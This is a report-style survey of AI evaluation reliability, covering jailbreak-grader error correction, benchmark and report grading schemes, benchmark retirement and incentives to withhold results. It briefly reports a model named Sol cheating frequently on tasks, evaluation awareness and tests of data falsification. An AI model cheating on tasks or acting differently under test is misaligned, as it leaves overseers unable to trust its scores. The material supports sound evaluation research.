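The comparison with a coin flip applies to difficult cases. One automated grader had already wrongly marked every harmless answer in the sample as harmful, and the audit left out the many plain refusals that graders easily classify correctly. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) got much better results from a dedicated safety classifier on 596 human-labelled answers. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. But all 596 answers came from a set made for validating a grader, so they may have been easier to grade than the answers in a real test.

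The Munich and Montreal team also corrected reported success rates by multiplying them by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that people judged harmful. With a precision of 22%, for example, a reported rate of 90% would fall to about 20%. Precision varied between attack methods, so the correction changed their ranking. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate.

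That method makes many attempts at each request, and each attempt is another chance for the grader to flag a harmless answer by mistake. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. The team recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

### Correcting for both kinds of error

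Multiplying an attack success rate by the grader's precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers that the grader missed. To correct for both errors, an evaluator needs the grader's sensitivity (the share of harmful answers it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless answers it passes). Evaluators can estimate these by having people label a sample of answers, including some that the grader passed.

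The observed rate is made up of harmful answers that the grader caught and harmless answers that it flagged by mistake:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

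*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the grader then flags harmful and harmless answers at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information about which answers are harmful.

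Suppose that a grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 flags 40% of answers. The true rate is (0.4 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The same case with 1,000 answers looks like this:

| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Grader passes | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The precision is 160 out of 400, or 40%, so multiplying the observed rate by precision would give 16%. This is four percentage points too low because it leaves out the 40 harmful answers that the grader missed.

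If the specificity is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the true rate is zero, because a grader that flags 40% of harmless answers would report a 40% success rate for a model that never gave a harmful answer. If the specificity is 0.5, the formula gives a negative rate, so the estimates must be wrong or distorted by chance.

Imperfect graders also make models look more alike. If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, a perfectly safe model would score 30% and a model that always complied would score 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw score is too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above that point. For this grader, the point is 60%, where the two kinds of error cancel out.

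Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the grader. In the example, an evaluator who ignored the grader's errors would report an interval of about 37% to 43%, which excludes the true rate of 20%. If people had labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers to measure the grader's errors, the corrected interval would be about 2% to 35%. With 1,000 of each, it would be 12% to 28%.

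Using human labels alone may be better than correcting the grader. If people labelled 200 answers chosen at random and found 40 harmful ones, the interval would be 15% to 26%, much narrower than the 2% to 35% from correcting this grader with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that, even with unlimited answers to grade, correcting a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity can beat direct human labelling only if the grader is right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven language models they tested met their condition on a benchmark of chatbot comparisons, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark.

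### Why one calibration fails for two models

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure a grader's errors once and use the same figures for every model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if one model gives more harmful answers than another, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models.

Automated graders' error rates probably differ between models. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of an answer could shift graders' error rates by up to 0.24. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two graders often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, but rarely did so with other models.

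They also give an example in which two models have the same true success rate, 50%, and a grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. The grader reports a success rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other. The sensitivities and specificities in the table follow from these figures, and the last two rows apply the correction.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
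| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Observed rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with model A's figures | 50% | 73% |
| Corrected with each model's own figures | 50% | 50% |

Correcting both models' results with the grader's sensitivity and specificity on model A increases the false gap from 14 points to 23. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here, so it enlarges any difference caused by the grader, and would enlarge it more if the grader were worse.

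Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a shared calibration ranked two models in the wrong order. The test measured accuracy on biology questions, not attack success, but the formula is the same. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Calibrating the grader separately for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which contains the true difference but is too wide to show which model is better. Another method, which depends less on the grader when the grader is poor, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

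Fiedler recommends comparing sensitivity + specificity − 1 between models before sharing a calibration, but warns that a small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. In the table, for example, this value is 0.6 for both models, so the check would not reveal a problem. Evaluators need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

### The AI Security Institute's method

AISI researchers have proposed a way to assess graders and models together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit a single regression to the scores that people and automated graders give to several models' answers. In simplified form:

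score = baseline + grader effect + model effect + effect of this grader on this model

The grader effect measures how strict or lenient a grader is overall, and the model effect measures how good a model's answers are. The last term measures whether a grader treats one model's answers differently, which a shared calibration does not account for. The method is Bayesian, so each effect comes with a range of plausible values. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* mostly uses examples scored from 1 to 10, but it explains that the approach also works for pass-or-fail grades, which are needed to calculate an attack success rate.

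In one example, a person and an automated grader both score two models' answers to 50 questions. The automated grader gives both models lower scores than the person does, so the evaluator can still tell which model is better. In the next example, each of two automated graders seems to favour the model from its own family. The evaluator can use a grader from an unrelated family or allow for the bias when interpreting the scores.

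The regression can also help explain why graders disagree. Dubois and colleagues simulated graders who agreed very poorly overall. Agreement rose substantially after they removed the effect of each grader's general strictness or leniency, so most of the disagreement had come from consistent differences in standards rather than random error. An evaluator can adjust for consistent differences, but reducing random error requires more data or a better grader.

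All of these examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large the biases of real graders are. The method also needs human scores for answers from each model, and it can't detect mistakes that the human graders also make.

### What a label should state

A usable label for an attack success rate would give the grader and its exact version, because an updated grader can make different mistakes. It would also state how well the grader agreed with people on this model's answers, and give the corrected rate as a range. For the example with 1,000 answers, it could read:

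> The attack success rate was 20% (95% interval 2% to 35%) after correcting for the grader's errors, and 40% before. The grader was [name and version]. In a check of 200 answers from this model, it flagged 80 of 100 harmful answers and 30 of 100 harmless ones. Each request had one attempt.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's performance separately for each model and, where relevant, each attack method. A single agreement figure, such as 80%, would not be enough, since the grader in their example was right equally often about both models and still gave them different attack success rates. The evaluator should also explain what people counted as harmful, because someone who excludes wrong or useless information will find fewer successes than the Munich and Montreal team did. Fiedler adds that if the grader is poor, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of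 looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

These checks take a lot of work. Comparing five models under four attack methods, with 200 human labels for each combination, would require 4,000 labels. Evaluators who can't collect that many can still publish the raw rates and name the grader, but they shouldn't rank models when the grader's errors could account for the difference in their rates.

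## Schemes for grading evaluation results and reports

METR's warning about Sol, Epoch AI's "Flawed" label and Anthropic's change logs all give reason to trust a result less, but their formats differ, so readers can't compare them. Several research groups have designed schemes that apply the same criteria to many benchmarks, reports or scores.

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scores benchmarks on their design and upkeep. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a standard for scoring how fully a developer documents a chemical or biological test. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that attaches warnings to individual published scores.

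| | BetterBench | STREAM | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the grade | A benchmark | A developer's account of a test | A published score and the benchmark behind it |
| Criteria | 46 | 28 | Four signals |
| Scale | 0, 5, 10 or 15 per criterion | 0, 0.5 or 1 per criterion | Warnings, plus a completeness score from 0 to 1 |
| Grader | The researchers | Any reader of the report | Software |
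| Coverage | 24 benchmarks | An illustrative report | About 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks |

All three schemes mainly grade documentation. None of them establishes that a test measures what its creators say it measures.

### BetterBench

BetterBench's 46 criteria cover how a benchmark's creators design, build, document and maintain it. Examples include defining the ability that the benchmark tests, publishing working code, reporting statistical uncertainty and naming a contact person. A benchmark earns 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if the creators mention the issue without dealing with it, and 0 otherwise. At least two of BetterBench's researchers scored each benchmark independently and then agreed on a final score. The researchers consider an average of 10 or more reasonably good.

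MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, scored lowest at 5.5. GPQA, the science benchmark that includes GPQA-Diamond, scored 11.0. Developers had reported scores on both for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 without mentioning the difference in quality. The benchmarks averaged 10.7 for design but only 6.1 for implementation. For 14 of the 24, the creators had neither tested the same model several times nor reported any statistical uncertainty. For 17, they provided no easy way to reproduce the original results.

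According to *Deprecating Benchmarks*, one review found errors in 6.49% of all MMLU questions and in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. BetterBench's low score for MMLU wasn't based on these errors. Reuel and colleagues didn't assess whether a benchmark is a valid test of its subject, because experts in each field would have to judge that.

The criteria also count equally, so naming a contact person adds as much to the score as reporting uncertainty. Benchmark creators could raise their score by meeting the easy criteria first. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such a benchmark would still be better than one that met no criteria.

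Readers also can't tell from a benchmark's grade whether an evaluator ran it properly. GPQA has the same good grade whether the host was reliable or cut answers short.

BetterBench continued after the paper as a website where its researchers planned to score new benchmarks and correct old scores. Three of them later worked on Evaluation Cards, which draws partly on the BetterBench criteria.

### STREAM

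STREAM's 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the evaluator built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with people, and the developer's interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A report gets 0 for missing the minimum, 0.5 for meeting it, and 1 for also meeting most or all of the fuller requirement. For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a margin of error, and full credit also requires the number of runs.

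Information counts only if it appears in the report itself. If a public benchmark comes with published human scores, a developer who uses it has to include them in its report. Developers can leave out details that might help someone make a weapon if they share those details with an independent body and include a statement from it.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and had five people try a near-final version of their scheme on two recent model reports, then revised the wording. They illustrate the grading with a stylised report instead of publishing scores for named developers, so the paper doesn't show how well real system cards would score.

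Some criteria are easy to apply to Anthropic's recent biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, in which graders estimated how long the teams' work would have taken without the model.

1. Results: the estimate of 15 days and the top feasibility score of 3 out of 10 are summary statistics, which earn at least half a point.
2. Comparison: the 8.4 days for Opus 5.5 give readers a reference point, which earns at least half a point where there is no human baseline.
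3. Falsifiability: a developer has to say what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Mowshowitz's complaint was that he couldn't tell what result would have crossed the threshold. If the card doesn't say, it gets 0.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model with its predecessor can have a "ratcheting" effect, because every model may look acceptable beside one that is only slightly weaker. They designed the first version of STREAM for benchmarks, and say that meeting it is not sufficient for studies of how much a model helps people. Developers are relying more on such studies as models reach top scores on older benchmarks, so the standard may not cover the most important biological evidence in new model cards.

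OpenAI's benchmark test of o3 on laboratory protocols would get mixed grades. It should earn the point for describing the answer format, because OpenAI turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and explained why. But it would get 0 for falsifiability, the gap Stein-Perlman criticised.

An invented passage shows how the whole rubric works:

> To test whether Model M could help a novice make a known virus, we asked it open-ended questions about faults in 120 laboratory protocols. Staff microbiologists with doctorates wrote the questions and marking scheme, and a language model graded the answers. We used the released version of Model M with its safeguards switched off. It averaged 61%, and twelve microbiologists with doctorates averaged 55%. We concluded that Model M does not cross our risk threshold, and released it with our standard safeguards.

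| Group | Points | What earns points | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.5 of 3 | The skill, the user and the virus | Why the test suits the threat, what score would be worrying, a sample question |
| Building and grading | 2.5 of 6 | Number of questions, answer format, authors of the marking scheme | Checks on the marking scheme; the grader's name, instructions and accuracy |
| Elicitation | 1.5 of 3 | Model version, state of the safeguards | Number of refusals; prompts, tools and limits |
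| Model's results | 0.5 of 3 | Average score | Reason for using the average, margin of error, results under other conditions |
| Comparison with people | 1 of 3 | The experts' number, qualifications and average score | Recruitment, margin of error, time and resources |
| Interpretation | 0.5 of 5 | The conclusion and the release decision | Weight of this test, what would have changed the conclusion, forecast, time for review, disagreements |

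The passage scores 6.5 out of 23, or 28%. The total is 23 instead of 28 because some criteria are alternatives. Three apply only when people grade the answers, and two only when there is no human comparison. A multiple-choice test without a human comparison would have a total of 19. Because the total varies, readers need to compare percentages, not raw points. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

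The missing details affect how readers should interpret the result. With 120 questions, the 95% interval for the model's 61% is about 52% to 69%, which includes the experts' 55%. The passage also doesn't explain why a model that may have beaten experts falls below the risk threshold. A developer could fill many of these gaps with little work, since McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of the criteria.

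### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards uses software instead of a human grader. The software collects scores from leaderboards, testing programs and volunteers, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, checks which details are missing, and displays four signals. By June 2026 it had collected results from 30 organisations on 5,816 models.

| Signal | What the software checks |
|---|---|
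| Reproducibility | Whether the record includes basic settings for rerunning the test |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields, such as the benchmark's purpose, scoring and limitations, contain information |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outside party reported the score, and what risks researchers associate with the benchmark |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model differ by more than 5% between set-ups or between parties |

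The software checked reproducibility for 50,461 groups of results, each covering one model, one benchmark and one scoring rule. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one basic setting. Most tests need only two: the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum output length. Tests of agents also need a plan and limits for the run, and no agent test in the database had either.

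A score may still be correct when a setting is missing. Another evaluator might reproduce the score with ordinary settings, or the original evaluator might have published the details somewhere the software didn't check. Even if every basic setting is reported, a result may be hard to reproduce because the signal doesn't cover hardware or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

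Developers seem to document these settings less often than outside evaluators do. In 180 cases where both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

The median completeness score across the 635 benchmarks was 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields. This is weak evidence that benchmark creators document their work badly, because the low score mostly reflects missing documentation cards. Another program writes these cards from papers and online sources. They supply most of the fields, but only 211 of the benchmarks had a matching card, so the median benchmark had none. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with cards scored 93% and those without scored 11%. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has a card and information in 26 of the 28 fields.

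For 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers had nothing to check it against. That party was not always the developer. For GPT-5, for example, outside parties had reported 87% of the results.

How often the remaining reports disagree depends on what is counted. Among the 1.8% of pairs with several reporting parties, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than 5%. Among 181 groups in which several organisations had reported scores by the same rule, 51.9% did. The first figure is probably lower because many of the pairs had no two scores that the software could compare. In one case, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on a mathematics test that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

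The 5% threshold is the same for every benchmark and does not account for random error, so the software can flag chance differences between small tests and miss real differences between large ones.

Mistakes in matching names also affect these figures. Reuel and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the software had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. Treating one benchmark as two can hide a second party's report, which inflates the 98.2%, while merging two benchmarks into one can produce a disagreement that doesn't exist.

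### Well-documented tests that are still invalid

The developer of Model M could add every missing detail to its passage and score 23 out of 23 without changing the test. The 61% result would still overstate the model's skill if the 120 protocols and their faults were in its training data. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard, STREAM, even if the evaluation is highly flawed, and that nobody should use STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe.

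SWE-bench Verified is an example of this problem. OpenAI documented how it had screened the benchmark's tasks, but its later audit still found faulty tests and contamination. METR also explained its scores for Sol in detail but did not trust any of them.

Documentation still helps people find invalid tests. Outsiders could examine SWE-bench Verified, for example, because its problems and tests were public. But someone has to look for the flaws, and a documentation grade doesn't show whether anyone has.

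Reuel and colleagues similarly warn that Evaluation Cards could be used for "safetywashing", in that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation. The researchers explain that completeness is different from quality and give no letter grades or pass marks, but accept that they can't fully prevent the misreading.

Readers who made that mistake would be especially misled about the confounds in the earlier cases. The framework behind Evaluation Cards lists contamination, gaming and evaluation awareness among the subjects evaluators should report on. But the completeness score does not count contamination, which appears only in free-text notes, and none of the four signals detects cheating or evaluation awareness. Reuel and colleagues plan to add a dedicated field for contamination.

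### A checklist for safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with validity. It reviews 210 safety benchmarks, makes ten recommendations and turns them into a checklist for benchmark designers. The checklist, first published in January 2026, lists guiding questions and the effort each item takes.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for known risks with fixed triggers, and 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 72 (34%) specify which risks they leave out. Thirty-six distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for doing so. A benchmark's documentation could disclose all these choices and score well under STREAM or Evaluation Cards, but the benchmark's pass rate would still be a poor guide to harm in real use.

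One recommendation is to adjust failure rates for how often people make each kind of request:

adjusted rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Yu and colleagues apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The last column below follows from their formula.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
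| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.90% |

The paper gives 1.15% for violence and 0.12% for sexual content. Neither figure matches the formula, and the two may have been swapped. The error changes which category seems most common, but not the general point that the refusal rates differ by at most 17 percentage points, while the highest adjusted rate is about 800 times the lowest.

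An adjusted rate still doesn't measure severity, even though one harmful answer about self-harm could matter more than many sexual ones. It also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, even if the answer is safe. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring severity separately, with a scale based on earlier research or professional standards.

### Official guidance and templates

Government institutes have so far issued advice instead of grades, as in the recommendations from the International Network and ISED. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on benchmark tests, AI 800-2, includes a template for reporting results.

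McCaslin and colleagues also provide a three-page template with blanks for each item in STREAM. A template helps evaluators know what to report and readers quickly find what is missing. Unlike grading, it doesn't require anyone to decide how many points a missing margin of error is worth. But readers then have to judge for themselves how much the omission matters, and many lack the time or expertise.

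### When to retire a benchmark

BetterBench has no criteria for retirement, because nobody can assess how creators retire a benchmark that is still active. *Deprecating Benchmarks* deals with that stage. It gives seven possible grounds for retiring a benchmark:

- the best models score close to the maximum
- models have memorised the answers
- the mix of questions or answers is unbalanced
- too many of the marked answers are wrong
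- the task no longer matters
- the benchmark rests on an outdated assumption
- the meaning of the task or its labels has changed

Retirement can be full or partial. In a partial retirement, the creators repair or remove the faulty parts and publish a new version, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. Whoever retires a benchmark would first assess it, then publish a report and notify users. The report would give the reasons, name any replacement, and explain how to interpret old scores. Government bodies or industry groups could also retire a benchmark, for example if its creators had abandoned it, and creators could appeal.

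Under the proposal, the European Union's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, would keep lists of retired benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Developers who sell models in the EU would have to update their system cards by a deadline. Epoch AI's "Flawed" label, by contrast, doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

SWE-bench Verified meets at least three of the seven grounds: high scores, contamination and faulty marking. But the proposal sets no thresholds and compares its criteria to case law that would develop through experience, so it wouldn't settle whether faults in 16.4% of the problems justify full retirement or only a repair. It also wouldn't prevent a repeat of OpenAI's mistake of recommending SWE-bench Pro as a replacement before auditing its tests. To guard against this, a retirement report could include who checked the replacement and how.

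### One grade or several marks

In medicine, researchers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence for each effect of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Raters then lower the grade for bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, indirect evidence or signs that some studies went unpublished.

No comparable scheme for AI evaluation results appears to be in use. BetterBench gives benchmarks an overall score and STREAM gives reports one, while Evaluation Cards deliberately avoids an overall grade. The nearest equivalent is in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey that rates confidence in 373 studies as high, moderate or low. It bases the ratings on peer review, the detail of the methods and the range of models, and describes them as "comparative aids rather than formal certainty grades".

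Ulurmak and Kurban also point out that the same study can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. For example, Apollo's test of data falsification is strong evidence that Astra did better than Sol on that task, but weak evidence about how Astra behaves outside tests. A single grade for the result would be wrong for one of the two claims. An evaluator could avoid this by grading each claim instead of the result, which is closer to what GRADE does.

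Single grades are useful because most people who use evaluation results can't assess graders, harnesses and confidence intervals for themselves. All the policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed for Evaluation Cards said people in their field needed clear takeaways. A short grade is also easier to repeat than a paragraph of caveats, and journalists dropped many of the longer qualifications about Sol and Astra.

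The main problem is how to combine different weaknesses. Averaging can hide a fatal flaw. Suppose a benchmark gets 15 points on each of nine criteria and 0 on the tenth, protection against contamination. Its average is 13.5, well above BetterBench's threshold for a good benchmark, even if every model has memorised the answers. Grading by the worst mark instead would give nearly every result a bad grade. The reproducibility warning in Evaluation Cards already has this problem. It appears on 96.5% of results, so it does little to help readers choose between them.

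Combining a model's behaviour with other factors can also make a score hard to interpret. As a demonstration, Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. They estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol's responses about suicide attempts was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5's. Each model gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The gap arose mainly because the researchers assumed that 59% of the teenagers used OpenAI's product and 3% used Anthropic's. The combined figure could help a health agency decide where to act first, but someone choosing a chatbot could easily take it to mean that Sol's answers were 14 times worse.

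Separate marks also record the direction of an error, which a single grade usually omits. A cautious rater might grade both results in this table "low", for different reasons.

| | Sol's time horizon of 11.3 hours | Fable 5's 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Large: 5 to 40 hours | Small: 92.7% to 96.6% |
| Main weakness | Frequent cheating | Public problems and faulty tests |
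| Likely direction | Too low if Sol could have solved the tasks honestly, too high if reviewers missed cheating | Memorised answers raise the score, and overly strict tests lower it |
| Possible remedy | Longer tasks and stricter instructions | New, private problems |

Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release would worry most about a capability score that is too low, while a customer choosing a coding tool would worry about one that is too high. A single grade of "low" doesn't help either of them, but a mark for each weakness does. Australia's reports on public services use these narrower labels to mark whether figures are comparable. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise recommend reporting a model's capability, its behaviour under attack and its developer's openness separately instead of merging them into one safety score.

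A scheme can combine a grade with separate marks, as GRADE does by having raters publish their reasons for lowering the certainty rating. An AI evaluator could grade one specific claim and list the weaknesses that lowered the grade, along with the direction in which each may bias the result. Ideally, someone other than the developer would do the grading, since developers benefit from good grades.

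Evaluators would still have to agree on how much each weakness should count. They can calculate random error and estimate a grader's mistakes from human labels. But they often don't know how much evaluation awareness changes a result, or in which direction, so any rule for grading that weakness would be largely arbitrary.

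## Whether withholding weak results changes what developers do

An evaluator who can't grade a weak result fairly can withhold it. This might encourage developers who want a published score to give the evaluator enough time and access. But a developer that expects a bad score might prefer the measurement to fail so that the score isn't published.

No study appears to have tested directly which of these happens. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) comes close by simulating evaluators whose income depends on the developers they test, but the version that uses language models had only two pairs of runs and established no effect. The rest of the evidence is indirect and consists of economic theory, a laboratory experiment and a few cases in which someone changed what they published.

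### Who withholds what

People use "withholding" for three different acts.

| Who withholds | What they withhold | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator | A result | The measurement is poor | A leaderboard lists no score until it has enough votes |
| A developer | A result | The result is unfavourable | A company tests several versions of a model and reports the best |
| A test's owner | Questions and answers | Models could train on them | Epoch AI keeps nearly all FrontierMath problems private |

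This section is about evaluators who withhold poor measurements. From outside, their silence looks the same as a developer's silence about a bad score.

Developers sometimes hide bad scores. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) list 44 ways of making results look better than they are, including the "file drawer", where researchers don't report negative results. They show that such practices exist but don't show how common they are.

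Two statistical checks found little sign of distortion in developers' published scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and those they hadn't. The difference gave no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight developers' models with its own runs. The published scores were 0.7 points higher on average, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant. But Epoch AI could check only published scores, so its comparison can't show how many bad ones developers left out.

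A test's owner can hide the questions and still publish the score. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows mathematically why hiding the questions can improve developers' behaviour. If developers know which tasks the evaluator will use, they can train only for those tasks. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a private pool, training broadly becomes the better strategy. The benefit fades as developers see more of the tasks. In one version of the model, the upper limit on the harm from narrow training grows in proportion to m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks drawn so far and N is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 drawn each round, the limit reaches 9% of its maximum after 10 rounds and 50% after 100.

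Private questions also make a biased test harder to detect. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) raises concerns about companies that sell training data to developers and also rank their models. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge both copies. Claude preferred the Claude-trained copy 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 49% of the time. To limit such problems, *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam in which the organisers publish the results first, then release the tasks and scoring scripts for anyone to audit.

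### Why silence can count as bad news

In 1981, Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) explained why hiding a bad result may not help. They studied sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. If buyers know that a seller has this information, they will take silence as a bad sign.

Suppose developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers judge any developer that withholds its score by the average of all withheld scores. If every developer withholds its score, readers assume each one scored 50, so developers that scored above 50 gain by publishing. The scores still withheld then run from 0 to 50 and average 25, so developers that scored above 25 publish too. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, in a process economists call unravelling, until only a developer with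 a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

Unravelling requires readers to know that a result exists, believe the published scores and draw the right conclusion from silence. Publishing must also have few drawbacks for the developer. If those drawbacks are equivalent to losing 10 points, unravelling stops at 20. A developer with a score of 20 would get the equivalent of 10 by publishing, which is also the score readers would assume if it stayed silent.

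In tests of dangerous capabilities, a high score may be bad news for the developer. Eriksson and colleagues note that a developer might understate what its model can do to avoid safety regulation. If only regulators read the results, withholding a score would suggest that it was high. But a high score for hacking may also attract customers, so people who see no score can't be sure whether the developer was worried about alarming regulators with a high score or disappointing customers with a low one.

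### When the evaluator withholds for poor quality

The argument fails if the evaluator withholds results only because the measurement is poor. A withheld score is then as likely to be high as low, and a reader who knows nothing else about the model should assume 50. A developer whose model would have scored 20 is better off than if the test had worked.

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers can promote the findings they like through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards. Access also affects how well a test works, because an evaluator who has a model for only two days, or can't read its reasoning, is more likely to get a result that isn't fit to publish.

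Suppose publishing a bad result would harm a developer by 10 units. If the developer gives the evaluator good access, there is a 10% chance that the evaluator will have to withhold the result, so the expected harm is 0.9 × 10 = 9. With poor access, the chance is 60% and the expected harm is 0.4 × 10 = 4. Giving poor access therefore reduces the developer's expected harm by 5.

Readers could remove this incentive by penalising developers who withhold results. If a developer loses s when a result is withheld, its expected loss is 9 + 0.1s with good access and 4 + 0.6s with poor access. Poor access therefore reduces the expected loss by 5 − 0.5s, which is positive unless s is at least 10. The penalty would have to be as large as the loss from a bad result, which would be unfair to a developer whose test failed by accident.

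A developer that expects a good result has the opposite incentive, since it would lose good publicity if the test failed. Poor access is therefore some evidence that a developer expects a bad result, but not proof, because a launch date can also leave little time for testing. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, for example, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to undermine the result.

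Evaluators who withhold weak results can also make it easier for developers to hide bad ones. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, analysed what happens when the public can't tell whether a silent company has any information to disclose. Suppose that evaluators withhold a share q of results for poor quality, whatever the score, and pass the rest to developers, who decide whether to publish. Readers see only that there is no score. Developers hide every score below some cut-off t, where publishing and staying silent are equally good. The cut-off therefore equals the average score of all the models without a published result:

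t = [50q + (1 − q)(t/100)(t/2)] / [q + (1 − q)(t/100)]

The first term in the numerator comes from the failed tests, which average 50, and the second from the hidden scores, which average t/2. Solving for t gives:

t = 100√q / (1 + √q)

If evaluators withhold nothing, developers don't hide any scores. If evaluators withhold 10% of results, developers hide scores below 24, and if they withhold 60%, developers hide scores below 44. An evaluator can prevent this hiding by announcing, whenever it withholds a score, that it ran the test and why it isn't publishing the score, because readers can then tell a failed test from a hidden one.

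### Whether readers distrust silence enough

Even when a result certainly exists, people may not draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In each round, one player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but couldn't lie about it. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more when the guess was high.

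If the unravelling argument held, players would have revealed every number above 1, and guessers would have taken silence to mean 1. Players revealed high numbers but often kept low ones secret. Many guessers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on the true numbers. Players mostly expected this, so hiding a low number was a sensible choice.

The experiment was simpler than AI evaluation. The guessers knew that a number existed and that the other player had chosen to hide it. People who read about AI models often don't know whether anyone ran a test, and they seldom learn the true score later. They are therefore probably even less sceptical than the guessers, so the penalty for silence would be too small to discourage developers from giving poor access.

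### What developers reported after February 2026

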